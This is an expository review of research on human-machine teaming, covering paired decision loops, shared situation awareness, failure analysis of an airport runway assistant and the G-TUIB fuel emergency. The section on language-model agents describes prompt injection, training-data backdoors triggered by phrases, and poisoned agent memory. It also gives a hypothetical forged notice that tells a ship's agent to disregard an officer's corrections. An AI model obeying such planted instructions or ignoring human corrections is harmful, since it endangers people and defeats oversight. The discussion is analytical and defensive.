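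The officer and the system can share their assessments at steps 4 and 6. At step 4, the officer discovers the disagreement only because the message includes the classification. If the display had shown only "Holding course", she would have known what the system had decided but not why. Step 6 is less informative because a helm order, like the override in a single loop, does not include what she expects the other vessel to do.

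Two loops therefore improve on one, because they represent the two interpretations separately and show how each could reach the other agent. An analyst can mark the exchanges on a paired-loop diagram and ask how each might fail. But neither of Blaha's arrangements includes a step that compares the interpretations. Each agent receives the other's output as one more observation and may interpret it in a way that leaves any disagreement hidden.

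Blaha recognized that exchanges can fail on either side. Engineers usually call a person "out of the loop" when she has stopped following what the automation is doing and cannot step in effectively. Blaha extended the term to machines. A machine can miss a message from the person and act on incomplete observations, or its designers may have given it a poor model of its user, which leads it to logical but wrong conclusions. She argued that if machines are to count as equal teammates, they should share responsibility for such failures. In practice, that responsibility would fall on their designers.

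### Can shared experience align two orientations?

To address the problem of separate orientations, Blaha drew on Boyd's account of how shared experience bonds human teams. She proposed that human and machine should likewise develop common orientations by operating together, with the machine using Human Models to interpret what the person does.

For this to work, experience has to change both partners. After a season on the fishing bank, the officer will know when the system tends to misclassify fishing boats. But if the system's developers fixed its parameters before the voyage, it will have learned nothing about her. A system that keeps learning could do better, but the two partners may learn different things from the same evening. The officer remembers that the boats put out nets at dusk, while the system slightly adjusts the probability that a vessel at four knots will change course.

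*"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on military command with AI, also argues that human-AI teams form shared mental models in a fundamentally different way from human teams, because people and AI systems communicate and process information differently.

Human Models could help to detect a mismatch. Suppose the system predicts that an officer who accepts its classification will leave the helm alone. If she reaches for it, she may expect the vessel to do something else, or she may be making room for a different ship, and the system would have to ask to find out which. If she does nothing, she may agree with the classification or may not have looked at it. The models also work in only one direction, and Blaha left ways of improving people's ability to reason about AI to future work. Her proposal is conceptual, so she did not test whether either measure brings orientations closer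 together.

*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) also describes human and machine as coupled loops, but it adds the missing check by defining what a good coupling requires. One requirement is "reference consonance", which means that one partner's aims and procedures do not contradict the other's, though they may differ. For example, two partners can work together even if one plans a trip by its duration and the other by its arrival time.

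In Schrills and Franke's model, each partner compares the consonance it perceives with the level it prefers. If it perceives too little, it changes the other's settings or its own approach and checks again. The officer's expectations about fishing boats belong to what Schrills and Franke call her cognitive frame, so this inner loop could repair the disagreement on the ship. But the loop starts only when a partner perceives a problem, and an officer who wrongly believes the system agrees with her has no reason to start it. Schrills and Franke present the model as a framework for design and leave open whether its qualities predict how users behave.

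### A common store of knowledge

Software engineers use a similar loop, MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan, execute, knowledge), to describe software that adjusts itself while running. One part of the software, the managing system, watches another part and changes it when necessary. The four activities in this machine's loop share a store of knowledge. *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), which traces the model to IBM, equates this knowledge with models that the managing system maintains for its own use. In the original design, no person shares the store, so it does not provide the shared memory that Blaha assumes human and machine lack.

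*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) adds people to each activity. Its example is a fleet of drones searching a river for a drowning person. The system monitors the rescuers' goals, workload and response times as well as its own sensors. Rescuers see continuously updated views, because a still picture can be out of date within seconds. They can also contribute to the plan, for instance by reporting that the victim wears a red sweater. One of the framework's eight requirements for teamwork is "common ground", defined as beliefs, assumptions and intentions that human and machine share.

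A drone might be able to drop a flotation device, but the device could get in the way if a rescue boat is about to reach the victim. Cleland-Huang and colleagues want the drone and rescuers to weigh together whether to drop it, rather than have the drone wait for an order or act unless somebody stops it.

Their procedure for uncertain sightings comes close to a shared assessment. When a drone detects a possible person, it calculates how likely the classification is to be right and how far image noise or unfamiliar conditions make that estimate unreliable. If reliability is low, it asks a rescuer, who watches the video and confirms or rejects the sighting. Unlike a helm order, this reply addresses the classification. But the drone asks only when its scores are low, so it does not ask about a mistaken classification that it scores highly. If nobody answers within the waiting period, responsibility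 returns to the drone, which still has no human assessment to compare with its own.

A conflict over altitude is harder to settle. Sunlight reflected from the river may disturb a drone's sensors and make it start an emergency landing. A rescuer orders it to climb, but when the drone resumes control, it starts landing again. Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest that the system should detect such a cycle and limit the drone's autonomy until a person restores it. This would keep the drone out of the water, although its altitude readings would remain wrong.

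They describe the framework as a vision. They had built only some of its parts into the full drone system, and they ran their formal studies of the user interfaces in a simulator. Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues (2024) later developed the framework at greater length in *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment*.

A common store is not enough for a shared assessment. Much of what a rescuer knows stays in her head until she enters it, and she may interpret an entry differently from the software that wrote it. The store can also lag behind events. In the drone system, the knowledge is spread across the aircraft and a ground station, which exchange data as needed, so rescuers may plan using stale data.

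A store would be more useful if it recorded disagreements. *MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for doing this in the memories of AI agents. When an agent receives a claim from another agent, it adds the claim, merges it with an equivalent one, links it to a related one, records a conflict or rejects it as outdated. In a conflict, the agent keeps both claims and links them as contradictory. A ship's store built this way could contain both "the vessel will give way" and "the vessel will not give way", along with who made each claim.

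Lovén and colleagues also tested what happens when a network splits and reconnects. In all 30 trials, the agents again agreed on the status of each claim, such as whether it was active or overruled. Under a simpler rule, where the latest entry overwrites earlier ones, they did so in 11. Agents that agree on a claim's status may still disagree about whether it is true, and the protocol leaves contradictions for somebody to resolve later. It can also erase a disagreement by merging claims that differ in meaning, which happened at a rate of 1.3% in a test on pairs of claims. The protocol connects software agents, so an officer would still have to put her expectation into words before the store could compare it with anything.

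### Language-model agents

Many current AI agents are language models that use tools in a loop. They read text from web pages, documents or messages, choose an action such as a search or a database query, and read the result. In Blaha's terms, what the model learned in training is part of machine intelligence, and the text it is working on is new information. The operating system and chips it runs on explain little about how it interprets either.

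Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, argue that an AI agent's observations and orientation are both untrustworthy. Observations are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads as data. A language model processes all text the same way and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it may follow from other text. Orientation is vulnerable because an attacker can plant material in the training data months before anyone uses the model, and a particular phrase may later trigger the behaviour the model learned from it.

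This is a serious problem for two loops that communicate through observation. In Blaha's concurrent arrangement, the machine receives a message from the human as one input among many. If a language-model agent ran the ship's navigation, the officer's correction might reach it as text alongside weather reports and notices to shipping. A forged notice could contain instructions to treat slow vessels as giving way and to disregard corrections, and the agent might follow them. Asking the agent for an explanation might not expose the problem, because the same compromised model would write the explanation.

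Memory creates a further difficulty for Blaha's appeal to shared experience. *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering* (Sun et al., 2025) describes an agent for operating apps that uses MAPE-K at two speeds. A fast loop corrects errors during a task, and a slow loop writes lessons into long-term memory afterwards. Such an agent could carry experience from one task to the next, but Raghavan and Schneier point out that stored conversations also preserve an attacker's instructions. Deleting the memory removes the lessons along with the attacker's instructions, and a summary may reproduce both.

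Raghavan and Schneier conclude that designers can make an agent any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. They call for "semantic integrity", which means checking how an agent interprets data as well as whether the data arrived unaltered. This is close to what a shared assessment requires, but they offer no method for it. Their essay reasons from how language models work and does not measure how often attacks succeed. A reader of Schneier's blog questioned their premise that nobody can build a reliable system on unreliable foundations, arguing that people rely on shops and hospitals run by fallible humans.

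The reader's objection is reasonable when the parts of a system can check each other independently. An officer on the bridge can look out of the window and see nets going into the water, whatever the agent has read. Her separate orientation is a safeguard, so a designer should not try to make it match the agent's too closely. In the integrated arrangement, an officer ashore loses this safeguard if she sees only what the agent shows her. To keep it, she needs another source, such as a camera feed that bypasses the agent or a radio link to the fishing boat.

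## Paired-loop diagrams as a way to find failures

Blaha's interacting loops give human and machine separate orientation stages, but a designer still has to work out what could go wrong between them. A paired-loop diagram (OODA²) helps with this by placing the human's and the machine's OODA steps side by side and marking each exchange between them with an arrow. On the ship, one arrow would represent the navigation system's message to the officer, "Holding course, vessel ahead giving way". Before anyone builds the display, an analyst can ask what would happen if the message came late or the officer misunderstood it.

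### Putting the operator into the model

Engineers increasingly design aircraft and command systems with linked digital models, a practice called model-based systems engineering (MBSE). These models often leave out people. According to the Air Force Institute of Technology's *Human Digital Twin and Modeling Guidebook* (2022), modellers usually treat operators as external actors who interact with the system in operation. Such a model is unlikely to represent how the whole system performs once people use it. Michael Miller, the institute professor who led work on the guidebook, adds in *Human Representation Taxonomy for Model-Based Systems Engineering* that digital models move design decisions earlier in development. If the models contain no people, engineers may make those decisions without knowing how people will affect the result.

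Miller also co-wrote, with LaMonica and Drnec, *Employing MBSE to Assess and Evaluate Human Teaming in Military Aviation Command and Control* (2022), which turned interacting loops into an engineering method. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes the method and builds on it. The human's and the machine's loops may run at very different speeds. As a proof of concept, LaMonica and colleagues used the paired loops to demonstrate specific failures.

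The 2025 version uses an activity diagram, a flow chart with a separate lane for each party's actions. Arrows within a lane connect each action to the next, and arrows between lanes show exchanges. Cleland-Huang and colleagues instead draw their drone framework with the human activities in an inner circle and the machine activities around them. Their layout shows what each side contributes to a stage, but separate lanes make it easier to follow a message from its sender to its effects.

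Larwood and colleagues at the British company Synoptix found two limitations in the 2022 method. It was not part of a structured analysis with a defined process and a way to identify the impact of a failure, and it lacked a taxonomy of failure modes. A few examples can show that a diagram reveals failures, but an analyst cannot use them to determine which kinds of failure she has yet to look for.

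### Five steps and two lenses

The revised method has five steps:

1. Draw an activity diagram of what the human and the machine do and decide.
2. Mark each point where an action by one leads to an action by the other. In a paired-loop diagram, the arrow always ends at the receiver's observe step.
3. Apply a general list of failure modes to each exchange.
4. Restate each general failure mode in terms of the particular system.
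5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects on the whole system.

The title's "left shifting" means moving this work earlier, or further left, on the project timeline, when design changes are still cheap. Larwood and colleagues concentrate on steps 2 to 4. They offer no fixed procedure for tracing, because it depends on the system, but they do suggest looking for arrangements that amplify or dampen a failure as it spreads. For example, two unstable components in a row may make an output fluctuate more, while a component that ignores small changes can settle it.

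In steps 3 and 4, the analyst examines each exchange through one or more "lenses", which are sets of questions. The human intent lens compares the designer's intended use of the output with the user's. The possible answers are use, misuse, abuse and disuse. Of the three failures, Larwood and colleagues illustrate only misuse, where a user relies on output she cannot understand, and disuse, where she has stopped paying attention to it. Abuse presumably covers deliberate use for a purpose that the designer ruled out.

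The machine behaviour lens consists of six questions about the output. The running example is a fictional assistant that recommends changes to an airport's runway schedule, and the last column below applies each question to such a system.

| Property | What the analyst asks | Possible failure in a runway assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable response to a given kind of input? | It recommends workable landing orders on calm days but often fails in high winds |
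| Bias | Do the unacceptable responses follow a persistent pattern? | It regularly places long-haul flights too late |
| Variability | Does the same input, presented repeatedly, produce the same response? | Two identical requests produce different landing orders |
| Stability | How much does the output change after a small change in the input? | One aircraft slows slightly and the whole order changes |
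| Uncertainty | How does the system handle inputs of differing confidence, and how does it report confidence in its output? | It treats a rough arrival estimate as exact |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gracefully near or just outside the conditions the system was designed for? | Its recommendations become useless when a storm diverts a dozen aircraft at once |

The questions overlap, but accuracy concerns how often a system fails, while bias concerns whether its failures follow a pattern. Larwood and colleagues use the word "acceptable" for responses because some systems, such as image generators, have no single correct output. Landing orders also have no single correct answer, since several may be safe.

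A warning light that turns green above 50% and red below will flicker when the reading hovers around 50%. Designers can often prevent this instability with hysteresis, which means requiring a larger change before the output switches back. A runway assistant might keep its current recommendation unless a new order would save at least two minutes. This rule could also suppress a small but important change, so it would need an exception for emergencies.

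### The runway assistant, from cause to mitigation

In the example, an aircraft requests an unplanned landing and somebody has to decide where it fits into the queue. The paired-loop diagram covers this one activity, "Determine Landing Sequence". The controller and the assistant each assess the available data and work out where to insert the aircraft. The assistant displays its recommendation, and the controller observes it, then either accepts it or uses their own plan.

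Larwood and colleagues examine the moment at which the controller observes the recommended sequence. The information leaves the machine's decide stage and arrives at the human's observe stage. They list three specialised failure modes for this exchange:

- The recommended sequence changes frequently. The general failure mode is unstable output.
- The operator finds the recommendation incomprehensible.
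- The operator can understand the recommendation, but only after too much thought. This and the previous entry are both forms of output that people cannot understand in time.

They trace the incomprehensible recommendation in both directions. Upstream, they find two possible causes. The assistant may be working with data at the edge of its operating envelope, where its performance degrades, or small changes in its input may keep altering the sequence. Downstream, the controller must choose between the recommendation and their own judgement. If the controller cannot understand it in time, the assistant provides no benefit.

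The failure may also affect how the controller treats later recommendations. After several incomprehensible ones, the controller may rely on the assistant too little, by no longer looking at its output (disuse), or too much, by accepting a sequence without understanding it (misuse). A designer who guards against only one of these problems may encourage the other.

For data at the edge of the envelope, Larwood and colleagues propose that the system notify the controller when it approaches the limits of its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. They also propose extending that domain to leave a safety margin around expected conditions. They acknowledge that a system may not easily detect the edge and that validating such a domain is an open research problem. For misuse and disuse, they suggest training that helps operators trust the system to the right degree, attention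 to workplace culture, output that is easier to understand, and monitoring for unusual patterns in the recommendations operators accept.

Monitoring acceptance has the same weakness as the countdown on the uncrewed boats, because an accepted recommendation does not show whether the controller agreed with it or had stopped checking. To find out, an airline or airport would need to know what the controller expected before the recommendation appeared.

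### The fuel emergency behind the example

The example was inspired by a real incident that involved no AI assistant. *Boeing 787-8, G-TUIB* (Air Accidents Investigation Branch, 2025) describes a flight from Cancún to Manchester on 21 December 2023 with 301 people on board. Strong crosswinds had created a queue at Manchester, so the crew asked to divert to East Midlands Airport, their planned alternative. A controller there told them the airport could not accept an aircraft of that size. They went to Birmingham, where a windshear warning (for a sudden change in the wind) made them abandon their approach 240 feet above the ground. They then declared a fuel emergency.

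Birmingham's radar controller told G-TUIB's crew to expect to fly 25 nautical miles before landing and transferred them to a second controller, who sat beside him. The second controller already had another aircraft, HA-LZY, on his frequency and placed it ahead of G-TUIB. HA-LZY then flew through the approach line before settling onto it, and G-TUIB had to fly farther. G-TUIB flew 53 miles between its two approaches.

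G-TUIB landed safely with 1,250 kg of fuel, below its final reserve of 1,911 kg, which is meant to last for thirty minutes of holding. The AAIB estimated that the extra distance used about 400 kg. Without the extra distance, the aircraft would still have landed below its reserve, but it would have had more fuel for another attempt if the second approach had failed.

The second controller's colleague had told him about the emergency, and the AAIB describes him as "fully aware of the situation". An internal investigation by Birmingham air traffic control concluded that a complex situation and a high workload led him to miss the opportunity to put G-TUIB first. Afterwards, the unit reminded controllers to give an aircraft in an emergency an uninterrupted approach and to rearrange other traffic if necessary.

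In this incident, a software assistant could have proposed moving HA-LZY out of the way. But the controller was already overloaded, so a recommendation that takes too long to understand is a realistic failure mode. The incident also shows that good awareness does not guarantee a good decision, because the controller had received and understood every message about the emergency.

### When two agents read the same data differently

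Every exchange ends at the receiver's observe step, which is consistent with Boyd's diagram. But agents interpret messages in the orient step, where no arrow crosses between lanes. An analyst who examines only the arrows may conclude that a message arrived intact and miss that the receiver took it to mean something else.

The term "minimum fuel" from the G-TUIB incident provides a test. Before the emergency, the crew reported that they would be on minimum fuel. The term means that an aircraft is committed to landing at a particular airport and cannot accept further delay without risking its final reserve. It is not an emergency declaration, and the British procedures that the AAIB quotes do not require controllers to give such an aircraft priority.

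Suppose an aircraft reports minimum fuel to an airport that uses the fictional assistant. The assistant follows the procedures and places it third in the landing order. The controller has the same report and radar picture, but has just watched two aircraft abandon their approaches because of the wind. The controller expects a missed approach would turn minimum fuel into an emergency, and wants the aircraft to land first. The assistant's recommendation is stable, easy to read and consistent with its design.

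The diagram of this disagreement shows each party's own assessment and the controller's choice between two landing orders. It does not show why the orders differ, because the parties exchange a landing sequence but not the assumption that the first approach will succeed. Like the ship officer's helm order, the controller's choice reaches the machine without the reasons for it. Using the two lenses would not lead an analyst to add these reasons, since the assistant has worked as intended and the controller has neither misused nor ignored it.

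An analyst could still find the problem in step 5 by following the fuel report through both orient steps and asking what each party would take it to mean. The method allows the analyst to make this check routine by adding "sender and receiver attach different meanings to the same information" to the general failure modes, and by drawing a further exchange in which the assistant displays its main assumption. Larwood and colleagues propose neither addition, though they encourage others to develop new lenses. Their entry for an incomprehensible recommendation comes close, because comprehension is part of orientation, but it covers a controller who cannot understand the output, not one who interprets the same facts differently.

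The *Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness* (2018) suggests a way to fill in the orient boxes. It also represents several actors as interacting OODA loops, and it lists possible inputs and outputs for each step. In the orient step, an actor's knowledge and beliefs influence how it turns observations into a model of the situation. Writing those beliefs next to each orient box would show how the same observations could lead to different conclusions. The actors can also observe one another's states and goals, so each might reason about what the other thinks of its own thinking, and so on until limits on computation stop the regress. In the runway case, the controller would only need to know what the assistant assumed about the approach.

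Some displays are already designed to show more than a conclusion. In *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, Couch and Miller (2025) propose one for fighter pilots who must decide whether another aircraft is friendly, neutral or hostile. For each hypothesis, the system calculates how far the evidence supports that hypothesis, how far the evidence supports an alternative, and how much remains unknown. The pilot can see, for example, that the system's overall assessment is "enemy" while one sensor also supports "neutral", and can then decide which sensors to rely on or look for more information.

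On a paired-loop diagram, this would be a richer exchange than a bare recommendation, and it would answer the question about uncertainty well. But the display compares the machine's sensors only with one another, so the pilot has to notice any difference between the machine's view and their own, and the pilot's knowledge of a friendly flight in the area would not reach the system.

### When two agents agree and are both wrong

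The East Midlands part of the G-TUIB incident shows how an error can pass through a series of exchanges without causing any disagreement. The airport's Airfield Operations unit told air traffic control that it could accept only two Boeing 737-800s or aircraft of equivalent size. Anything else would depend on the ground handling agent's capacity at the time. The controller who answered the crew at 07:31 left out this condition and said that the airport could not accept an aircraft of their size.

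For several minutes, the controller and the crew agreed, apparently wrongly, that East Midlands could not take a Boeing 787. At 07:36 an air traffic control assistant asked another office, the Centre Control Room, and learned that it could. The controller tried to contact the crew at 07:40 but received no reply, and a minute later Manchester approved their diversion to Birmingham. East Midlands has since made the Centre Control Room responsible for telling controllers which aircraft the airport can accept.

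The exchange between controller and crew would have appeared to work to an analyst who looked at nothing else. The message was clear, and the crew understood it and acted on it. Tracing upstream would have revealed the missing condition, provided the diagram included Airfield Operations. This is a strength of step 5, but the result depends on where the analyst stops drawing. A diagram with lanes only for the crew and the controller would leave out the source of the error.

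If the runway assistant and the controller both rely on an outdated wind report, the diagram can show one source leading to two observe steps. This kind of joint error is visible because it passes along the arrows in the diagram. The analyst can then add a second source or a check on the report's age.

Joint error is harder to see when the controller forms an opinion after reading the assistant's recommendation, because the diagram shows two assessments even though the controller may have adopted the assistant's. An activity diagram shows the order of actions, so a designer could change that order and have the controller enter a plan before seeing the assistant's. The two plans would then be a more independent check on each other, though this would take some extra time. The diagram cannot show how large the risk is. Estimating correlated error requires knowing how often the assistant is wrong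 and how often the controller is wrong on the same occasions.

Research on human judgement offers some of the missing detail. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reviews models of people that engineers can use to test future aircraft and air traffic systems by simulation or mathematical proof. It also organises basic human abilities by observing, orienting, deciding and acting, then covers human failure modes and hidden states such as workload and trust. Wang and Pinto point out that safety analysts have traditionally included operators only as a way to mitigate hazards, although operators can fail too.

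One model in their survey, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced in 1952, fits the runway problem well. It uses two statistical equations, one relating a set of cues to a person's judgement and the other relating the same cues to the actual outcome. For a controller, the cues might be an aircraft's fuel, its distance and the wind, and the judgement might be how long it can safely wait. An analyst could add a third equation for the assistant. Different weights on the same cues would show that the controller and assistant read the data differently, and similar errors would show that the two tend to be wrong together. This would require many recorded decisions, so it suits routine landings better than rare emergencies.

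### Limits and the missing comparison

Larwood and colleagues expect analysts to adapt their method to each system, and they restrict it to failures that arise because an autonomous system is present. They leave the operator and the interface to human factors engineering, and the performance of the system to systems safety engineering. This division is practical, but the G-TUIB incident falls mostly under human factors. Joint error also crosses the boundary, because finding it requires studying the controller and the assistant together.

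They plan to develop more lenses, such as ones for resilience, human factors and security, and mention time-dependency as another possibility. They also imagine a standard library of components and behaviours that dampen particular failures, so that a designer who finds an unstable recommendation could choose a tested remedy. A lens for interpretation would fit these plans and help shared assessment more than a longer list of machine faults would.

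Their main claim is that the method identifies risks earlier and makes development less risky. This is plausible because the analysis needs only a diagram, but their only evidence is one invented example. They report no trial in which engineers used the method on a real project and no comparison with another method, so it is unknown whether the lenses would help analysts find failures that an experienced engineer would otherwise miss.

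Researchers could compare paired-loop diagrams with STPA. Pennington's *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design* applies a version of STPA for coordination between decision-makers to a Loyal Wingman design, in which uncrewed aircraft accompany a crewed one. The analysis produced 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, from which Pennington derived 83 design considerations. These numbers do not show that STPA is better, since nobody has analysed the same design with paired loops and a long list may contain many minor or repeated entries. Two teams could each apply one method to the same design and record how long the work took. Independent reviewers could then judge which serious failures each team had found, including cases in which human and machine misunderstood each other even though no message was lost or misdirected.

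## The case that assessment belongs to the whole team

A paired-loop diagram puts the officer's interpretation in one box and the navigation system's in another. Some human factors researchers instead study the officer, the system and the displays between them as one unit. They look for the team's assessment in what the members pass to one another rather than in either box.

An early version of this view is the joint cognitive system, which Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, two founders of cognitive systems engineering, developed from the early 1980s. They count a person and a machine as one system if together they keep some process under control. On the ship, an analyst would ask whether the officer and the navigation system together stay clear of other traffic, and which disturbances they can cope with, before asking what either believes. The boundary of the system depends on the question.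 The bridge is enough for studying how the ship avoids a fishing boat, but to study how it enters a crowded harbour, an analyst would include the harbour's traffic controllers.

But a joint system can stay in control without a shared assessment. An officer who overrides the navigation system every time the ship crosses the fishing bank keeps the ship safe, even though her assessment of the boats never matches the navigation system's. To explain this, an analyst needs to know which member of the joint system holds which knowledge and how it reaches the others.

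### Awareness spread across people and devices

Distributed situation awareness is an attempt to answer that question. In 2006, Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, applied Endsley's three levels to a whole system instead of a single mind. Their example is a fire crew with a handheld gas analyser:

| Agent | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
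|---|---|---|---|
| Gas analyser | Senses the level of toxic gas | Compares the level with a threshold | Indicates that prolonged exposure could damage health |
| Firefighter | Reads the meter | Judges that the level is a personal risk | Needs to leave the building |
| Incident commander | Sees the firefighter pause in the doorway | Judges that the gas endangers the crew | Switches to a defensive response |

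No member of this chain has all the information. The commander never sees the reading, and the analyser contains no information about the crew. Stanton and colleagues therefore define distributed situation awareness as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". They call the analyser aware only in the sense that it holds information relevant to the situation.

In Stanton and colleagues' theory, agents with different goals should have different views, as long as those views are compatible. One agent can also make up for a gap in another's awareness, as the analyser does for a firefighter who has not noticed the gas. For this to work, agents need to know who is likely to know what, which Stanton and colleagues call "meta-SA". They consider the links between agents more important than the agents themselves, because good information is useless to an agent that does not know where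 to get it.

The doorway example also shows how easily such a link can fail. The commander takes the pause as a sign of danger, although the firefighter might only be waiting for a colleague. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that communication through custom and behaviour may cause problems for people new to a system. The commander then orders the crew back to the vehicles without giving the reasons, as the ship officer did with the helm order.

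### The dispute with Endsley

Endsley and Stanton disagree about where awareness is located. The abstract of *Is situation awareness all in the mind?* sorts the answers by discipline. Psychologists place awareness in people's minds and treat a team's awareness as the sum of its members' awareness. Engineers place it in the displays and other objects that people use. Systems ergonomics, Stanton's tradition, places it in the interaction between people and objects.

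Endsley's account is psychological, but it does not simply pool what the members know. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report by a committee that Endsley chaired, follows her in defining team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that his or her own responsibilities require. A fact does not count toward it if no one who needs the fact knows it. Suppose the navigation system detects nets in the water and shows them on a page that the officer has not opened. Endsley would conclude that the officer lacks awareness she needs. Stanton would conclude that the system as a whole holds the knowledge but that a link has failed. Both would want the nets shown on a display she looks at.

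The sources differ more over the effects of sharing. Endsley expects teams to perform better when members have a consistent picture of the points their goals have in common. The National Academies cite four studies in which shared awareness predicted team performance, and a 2021 review in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance of some kind. These counts don't include any studies that looked for the relationship without finding it, and most of the evidence comes from people working with people.

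Stanton and colleagues warn that requiring team members to exchange their mental models can make awareness worse. It may bring up knowledge the task doesn't require, delay action on new information, or draw attention to the wrong links. They also speculate that workload and uncertainty rise with the number of things a team has to keep track of, but say this needs testing.

In practice, the two sides would give the designer of a navigation display much the same advice. One version of the display could show how the system has classified the vessel ahead, and another could show its classification of all thirty vessels within radar range. Both theories support showing the officer only the vessel she must avoid. Stanton's theory predicts that the full set could distract her. Endsley's side also warns against overload, and the National Academies recommend displays suited to each role, with filters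 that people can switch on when they want to see a teammate's view.

The remaining disagreement is over what team members must have in common. The abstract of *is it really better to share* presents a choice between members having the same picture and having different but compatible ones. On the ship, "fishing boat" and "slow vessel" are compatible views, while "about to put out nets" and "giving way" are not, because they call for different courses. Stanton and colleagues offer no general test for compatibility. Endsley's definition is more useful here because, to apply it, the analyst has to list the points on which two members need the same understanding.

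In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley replied that her critics had misunderstood her model. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) defended the distributed view against Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who had questioned the whole concept of situation awareness. It argued that Dekker would be right if the concept meant only that a human component had broken, but that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. An investigator who accepts this will look for a missing link before blaming an inattentive officer, but may still find that the link worked and the officer misjudged what it delivered.

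### How each side measures awareness

Endsley's best-known method is to pause a simulation without warning, blank the displays and ask each participant about the situation. Researchers might ask two officers, for example, what the vessel ahead will do next. They then compare the answers with one another and with the true state of the simulation. The comparison measures agreement directly, but only on the questions the researchers thought to ask, and the method can't be used on a real voyage because the voyage can't be paused.

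Stanton and colleagues' method starts from observation and interviews. They tried it at HMS Dryad, a Royal Navy school with simulators of a Type 23 frigate's operations room. Crews there faced threats from aircraft, surface ships and submarines. An observer sat behind either the anti-air warfare officer or the principal warfare officer and plugged into the console to hear the radio traffic. The crew sat side by side but talked mainly through headsets, with access to 20 external radio circuits, a shared internal line and up to 40 direct connections.

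The researchers then built a map of the knowledge the system needed:

1. They interviewed an expert about each kind of threat, with questions such as "What features were you looking for when you formulated your decision?"
2. They reduced the answers to "knowledge objects". For example, a remark that the plan depends on the nature of the threat, the available intelligence and the climate yielded *threat*, *intelligence* and *weather*.
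3. They linked the objects with simple relations such as "has", "knows" and "causes", and marked which objects each phase of the operation used. Experts checked the result.

The finished network contained 64 objects, and Stanton and colleagues treated the twelve with five or more links as central. Identifying targets used five of the twelve, while engaging targets and positioning the ship each used ten. *Intelligence* mattered only in planning, but the enemy's *intent* mattered in five of the seven phases. Most information passed through the two warfare officers, so if either misunderstood it, the error could spread widely.

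The network helps analysts find out what a team has to know and when, but it represents an ideal set of knowledge for the mission, and Stanton and colleagues suggest building it afterwards. It also records that two people both use *intent*, but not what each thinks the enemy intends, so two warfare officers who disagree about an approaching aircraft would produce the same network as two who agree. *Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System*, by Stewart, Stanton and colleagues, extends the approach to the crew and equipment of the Boeing E-3D Sentry radar aircraft. It likewise assumes that members may hold very different but compatible parts of the picture.

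On the frigate, differing views of the situation were also a safeguard. The officer of the watch kept a visual lookout from the bridge and could overrule the operations room if a manoeuvring order seemed dangerous.

Researchers can also measure team awareness by watching what the team does. Saner et al. (2009) compare Endsley's definition with one from Gorman and colleagues, who define team awareness as "coordinated perceptions and coordinated actions". A researcher using Gorman's definition could send the ship an unexpected obstacle and record whether the right information reached the right member in time. This method doesn't require questioning the team, but one member could produce a good result by dealing with the obstacle alone.

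These methods need some adaptation for a human-autonomy team. A researcher cannot interview a navigation system about its expectations, but can read its prediction from a log if the developers recorded it. The National Academies' committee thought mismatches were especially likely in such teams because people and AI systems have different sensors and interpret information with different models. It wanted each side to keep an up-to-date picture of the task, its teammate and its own limits. For example, an officer should know when she is tired, and the system should be able to report when its predictions are poor. In 2022 the committee was still asking how much shared awareness human-AI teams need, and whether an AI system's awareness of its human teammate improves performance.

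### Common ground

Klein, Woods and their colleagues also brought the idea of common ground to the study of teams from research on conversation, in particular the work of the psychologist Herbert Clark. Common ground consists of the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share, know they share, and rely on to coordinate. Clark and Edward Schaefer described in 1989 how speakers add to it. One person says something, and the other gives evidence of having understood, such as a nod, a relevant reply or the start of the right action. They move on when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand.

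Klein and Woods emphasised that common ground wears away as events change, so partners must keep maintaining and repairing it. They also described a "basic compact", a usually unspoken commitment to help keep coordination going. A partner who can no longer do her part is expected to warn the other instead of quietly giving up.

The National Academies treat common ground as another name for shared situation awareness, but common ground requires both that the partners' pictures of the situation match and that each partner has reason to rely on the match. Of the team accounts, it is therefore the closest to a shared assessment.

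Armies already have procedures for building common ground. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in a paper on future military command, describe two. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent so the commander can correct misunderstandings before anyone acts. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission, including their routes, timing, risks and any resources they lack. A subordinate can repeat an order without understanding it, but a misunderstanding is much more likely to show in a detailed plan.

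Madison and colleagues use the battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003 to illustrate the danger of going without such briefings. Marine units, other ground forces and air support relied on radio during a rapid advance, and an American A-10 aircraft mistakenly attacked a Marine unit. This case alone doesn't show whether a face-to-face briefing would have prevented the attack, but it does show that forces can misunderstand one another even when their communication channels work.

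A navigation system could give something like a back briefing. Before the ship reached the bank, the system might display, "If a vessel ahead slows below five knots, I will expect it to give way," and the officer could correct the rule. But she could do so only for cases that she or the system had anticipated, and a fishing boat might do something the briefing did not cover.

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divides a shared mental model into a task model, which covers goals and processes, and a team model, which covers roles and expectations. The officer and the system may share both models before the voyage and still need to compare their views of a particular vessel within two minutes during it.

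### Designing for interdependence

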